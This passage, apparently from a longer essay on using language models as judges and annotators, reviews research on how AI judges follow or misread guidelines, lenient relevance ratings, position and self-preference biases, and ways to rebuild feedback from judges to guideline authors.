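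Halterman and Keith tested open models on three real codebooks, one with as many as 142 categories, and found that the models were limited in their ability to follow the instructions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) describes their later tests, in which they replaced category names with generic identifiers and swapped the definitions of different categories. Such changes can substantially alter performance.

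If a model works only from the definitions, calling a category "C7" instead of "protest" should make no difference. If the researcher instead swaps the definitions of "protest" and "riot", a model that follows the text will swap the two labels, so it will score worse against the original categories. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* therefore measures separately how well a model follows the new definitions and how far it keeps to the old ones.

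An AI judge may read a word such as "harmless" in its usual sense instead of the one the guideline gives. InstructGPT's guideline counted damage to property and the environment as harm, while a judge may check mainly for insults and dangerous advice. People also bring ordinary meanings to a guideline, but OpenAI's labelers could unlearn them through practice and feedback. The judge applies its usual meaning to every item unless the developer notices.

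*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that models follow explicit cues in a document but use what they remember from training when there are none. It traces this reliance on memory to names the model recognizes. For example, if an article names a well-known senator but doesn't mention her party, a model may supply the party from memory. The label could be true but still wrong for a task that asks what the article states. A human labeler who follows politics might do the same, but labelers know different things, while every copy of a judge has the same memory. A judge can also attach a famous person's reputation to someone who shares the name. Suggested remedies include masking names and testing judges on documents that don't contain the answer.

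A criterion's wording may also influence the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict an AI judge's pass or fail verdicts from the criterion alone. It did better than chance on criteria for health conversations and research questions. By itself, this is only weak evidence that wording matters, because some requirements are easier to meet than others. For example, most answers to a question about chest pain will recommend seeing a doctor, so most will pass a criterion that requires it.

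The researchers' next two experiments are more informative. In the first, another model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of answers from one chat model and 32.2% from another.

Some of these failures may come from the test rather than the judge. If "advises urgent care" becomes "advises waiting at home", an answer that mentions neither should fail both times, so an unchanged verdict would be correct. Bagaria and colleagues checked the altered texts by hand, but they acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed answers may have contributed. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, so the percentages don't describe the strongest judges. Still, they show why a developer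 should test a judge on a few reversed rules before trusting it to follow rules as written.

### Lenient relevance ratings

In search, AI judges may call too many documents relevant. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay et al., 2024) compared AI and human labels for search systems entered in TREC. The two sets of labels produced similar rankings of the systems, but the human assessors appeared stricter.

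Leniency doesn't change a ranking if it affects all systems equally. Suppose system X returns eight relevant documents out of ten and system Y returns six. A judge that accepts all the relevant documents and a quarter of the irrelevant ones gives X an average score of 8.5 and Y a score of 7, so X still ranks first. But if Y's irrelevant documents repeat words from the query and the judge accepts three of those four, Y scores 9 and ranks above X.

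Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a more basic objection in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). The judge's labels define a perfect score, so the test can't show that a system is better than the judge. A search system that ranked documents with the same model as the judge would look perfect, and a system that found relevant documents the judge had missed would lose points for it.

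Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that similar overall rankings are weak evidence if researchers will use the labels to measure future improvements. They also show that developers can build systems to suit the judge, using a TREC entry designed to earn a high automatic score.

One reply to Soboroff is that human labels impose a ceiling too, since a system gets no credit for a relevant document that the assessor wrongly rejects. Microsoft's GPT-4 labels also predicted real searchers' preferences better than its employees' labels did, so the AI ceiling may sometimes be higher. Neither point answers Clarke and Dietz, because few search systems rank results using the human assessor's own judgment, while many now use language models. Judging with a different model from the one that ranks the results would help, but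 less so if both models make the same errors.

AI judges can also be much too strict, as most of those that Rao and Callison-Burch tested on the learners' essays were. A developer therefore has to measure whether a judge is too lenient or too strict on each task.

### Order and self-preference

An AI judge may favor an answer because of its position. All nine of Kohli's judges tended to favor the answer labeled A on a set of preference pairs, despite a warning in the prompt against this.

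When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of answers, people changed their choices at least as often as the best AI judges did, so this instability isn't unique to AI. People's random changes mostly cancel out over many pairs, but a judge's consistent bias toward position A can decide many close calls the same way. Developers can correct for this by running each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. This takes twice as many runs, but the judge's first verdict doesn't influence its second, as it might with a labeler who remembers the pair.

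A judge may also prefer answers from its own model. Human labelers had no close equivalent of this bias when they rated text they hadn't written. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's own answers won about 10% more often when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude v1's about 25% more often. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and they considered the data too limited to settle the question. Those models are long out of date, so the figures can't be used as estimates for current judges. Kohli found that judges from the same family made slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families, but this is only indirect evidence about newer models. A developer can avoid the most obvious conflict by not using a model to choose between its own answers and a competitor's.

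### The lost channel back to the authors

Labelers sometimes told the people who wrote a guideline that it was unclear. In the summary project, OpenAI compiled an FAQ from its first few labelers' questions. Before hiring more people for the 1-to-7 ratings, the researchers had a small group try the task to find remaining points of confusion. Labelers could also record concerns about a question on the labeling website. These reports, which supplemented the chat room and office hours, could reveal a problem before it affected thousands of labels.

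An AI judge in an ordinary pipeline doesn't report problems with its instructions. If the prompt requires it to answer A or B, it does so even when a rule contradicts itself. InstructGPT's researchers revised instructions that labelers found confusing, but a judge's output would not have revealed the confusion. Production labeling had already made it harder for human labelers, including Bard's raters, to report such problems.

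A developer can rebuild part of the feedback channel. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) adapts the usual pilot phase, in which several people label the same documents and the guideline's writers revise it where the labels differ. In the adapted version, a model labels the documents, and researchers compare its labels with trusted ones and revise the guideline. OpenAI's content moderation team used a similar cycle with GPT-4. A judge can also write a reason for every verdict, which would be too expensive to get from people, and software can log every disagreement between judges.

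In Kohli's data, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and the majority was wrong on 36.9% of those. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 9.1% of them. A developer who logged disagreements and sent every disputed item to a person would find about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but would have to review 68% of the items and would get no warning of the remaining 29 or so mistakes. A judge's confidence is also an incomplete guide, because other judges were especially likely to repeat Jev's most confident errors.

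An AI judge's written reasons may also fail to reveal gaps in the guidelines. A human labeler who asks what "high stakes domain" covers has identified such a gap. An AI judge may instead treat the phrase as excluding a tenant's letter and give a fluent explanation that omits this assumption. The explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. Someone who knows the intended meaning still has to read the reasons, and will read only a sample when there are thousands.

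Small sets of trusted labels can reveal errors that all the judges share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to estimate a judge's error rates and correct its overall results. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad answers, wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and flags 24% of all answers. The true share of bad answers is then (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. The correction doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong or which sentence in the guideline misled it.

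Even when the authors find the sentence, correcting a judge takes more work than correcting a person. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) observes that human trainees absorb corrections, while a model needs the lesson in writing. Writing it down leaves a record that the next judge or labeler can use, which an answer in a chat room often doesn't. Developers could also give the judge a third option, "the guideline doesn't settle this", and send those cases to the authors. They could test this by including cases on which the authors disagree and checking whether the judge flags them more often than clear ones.
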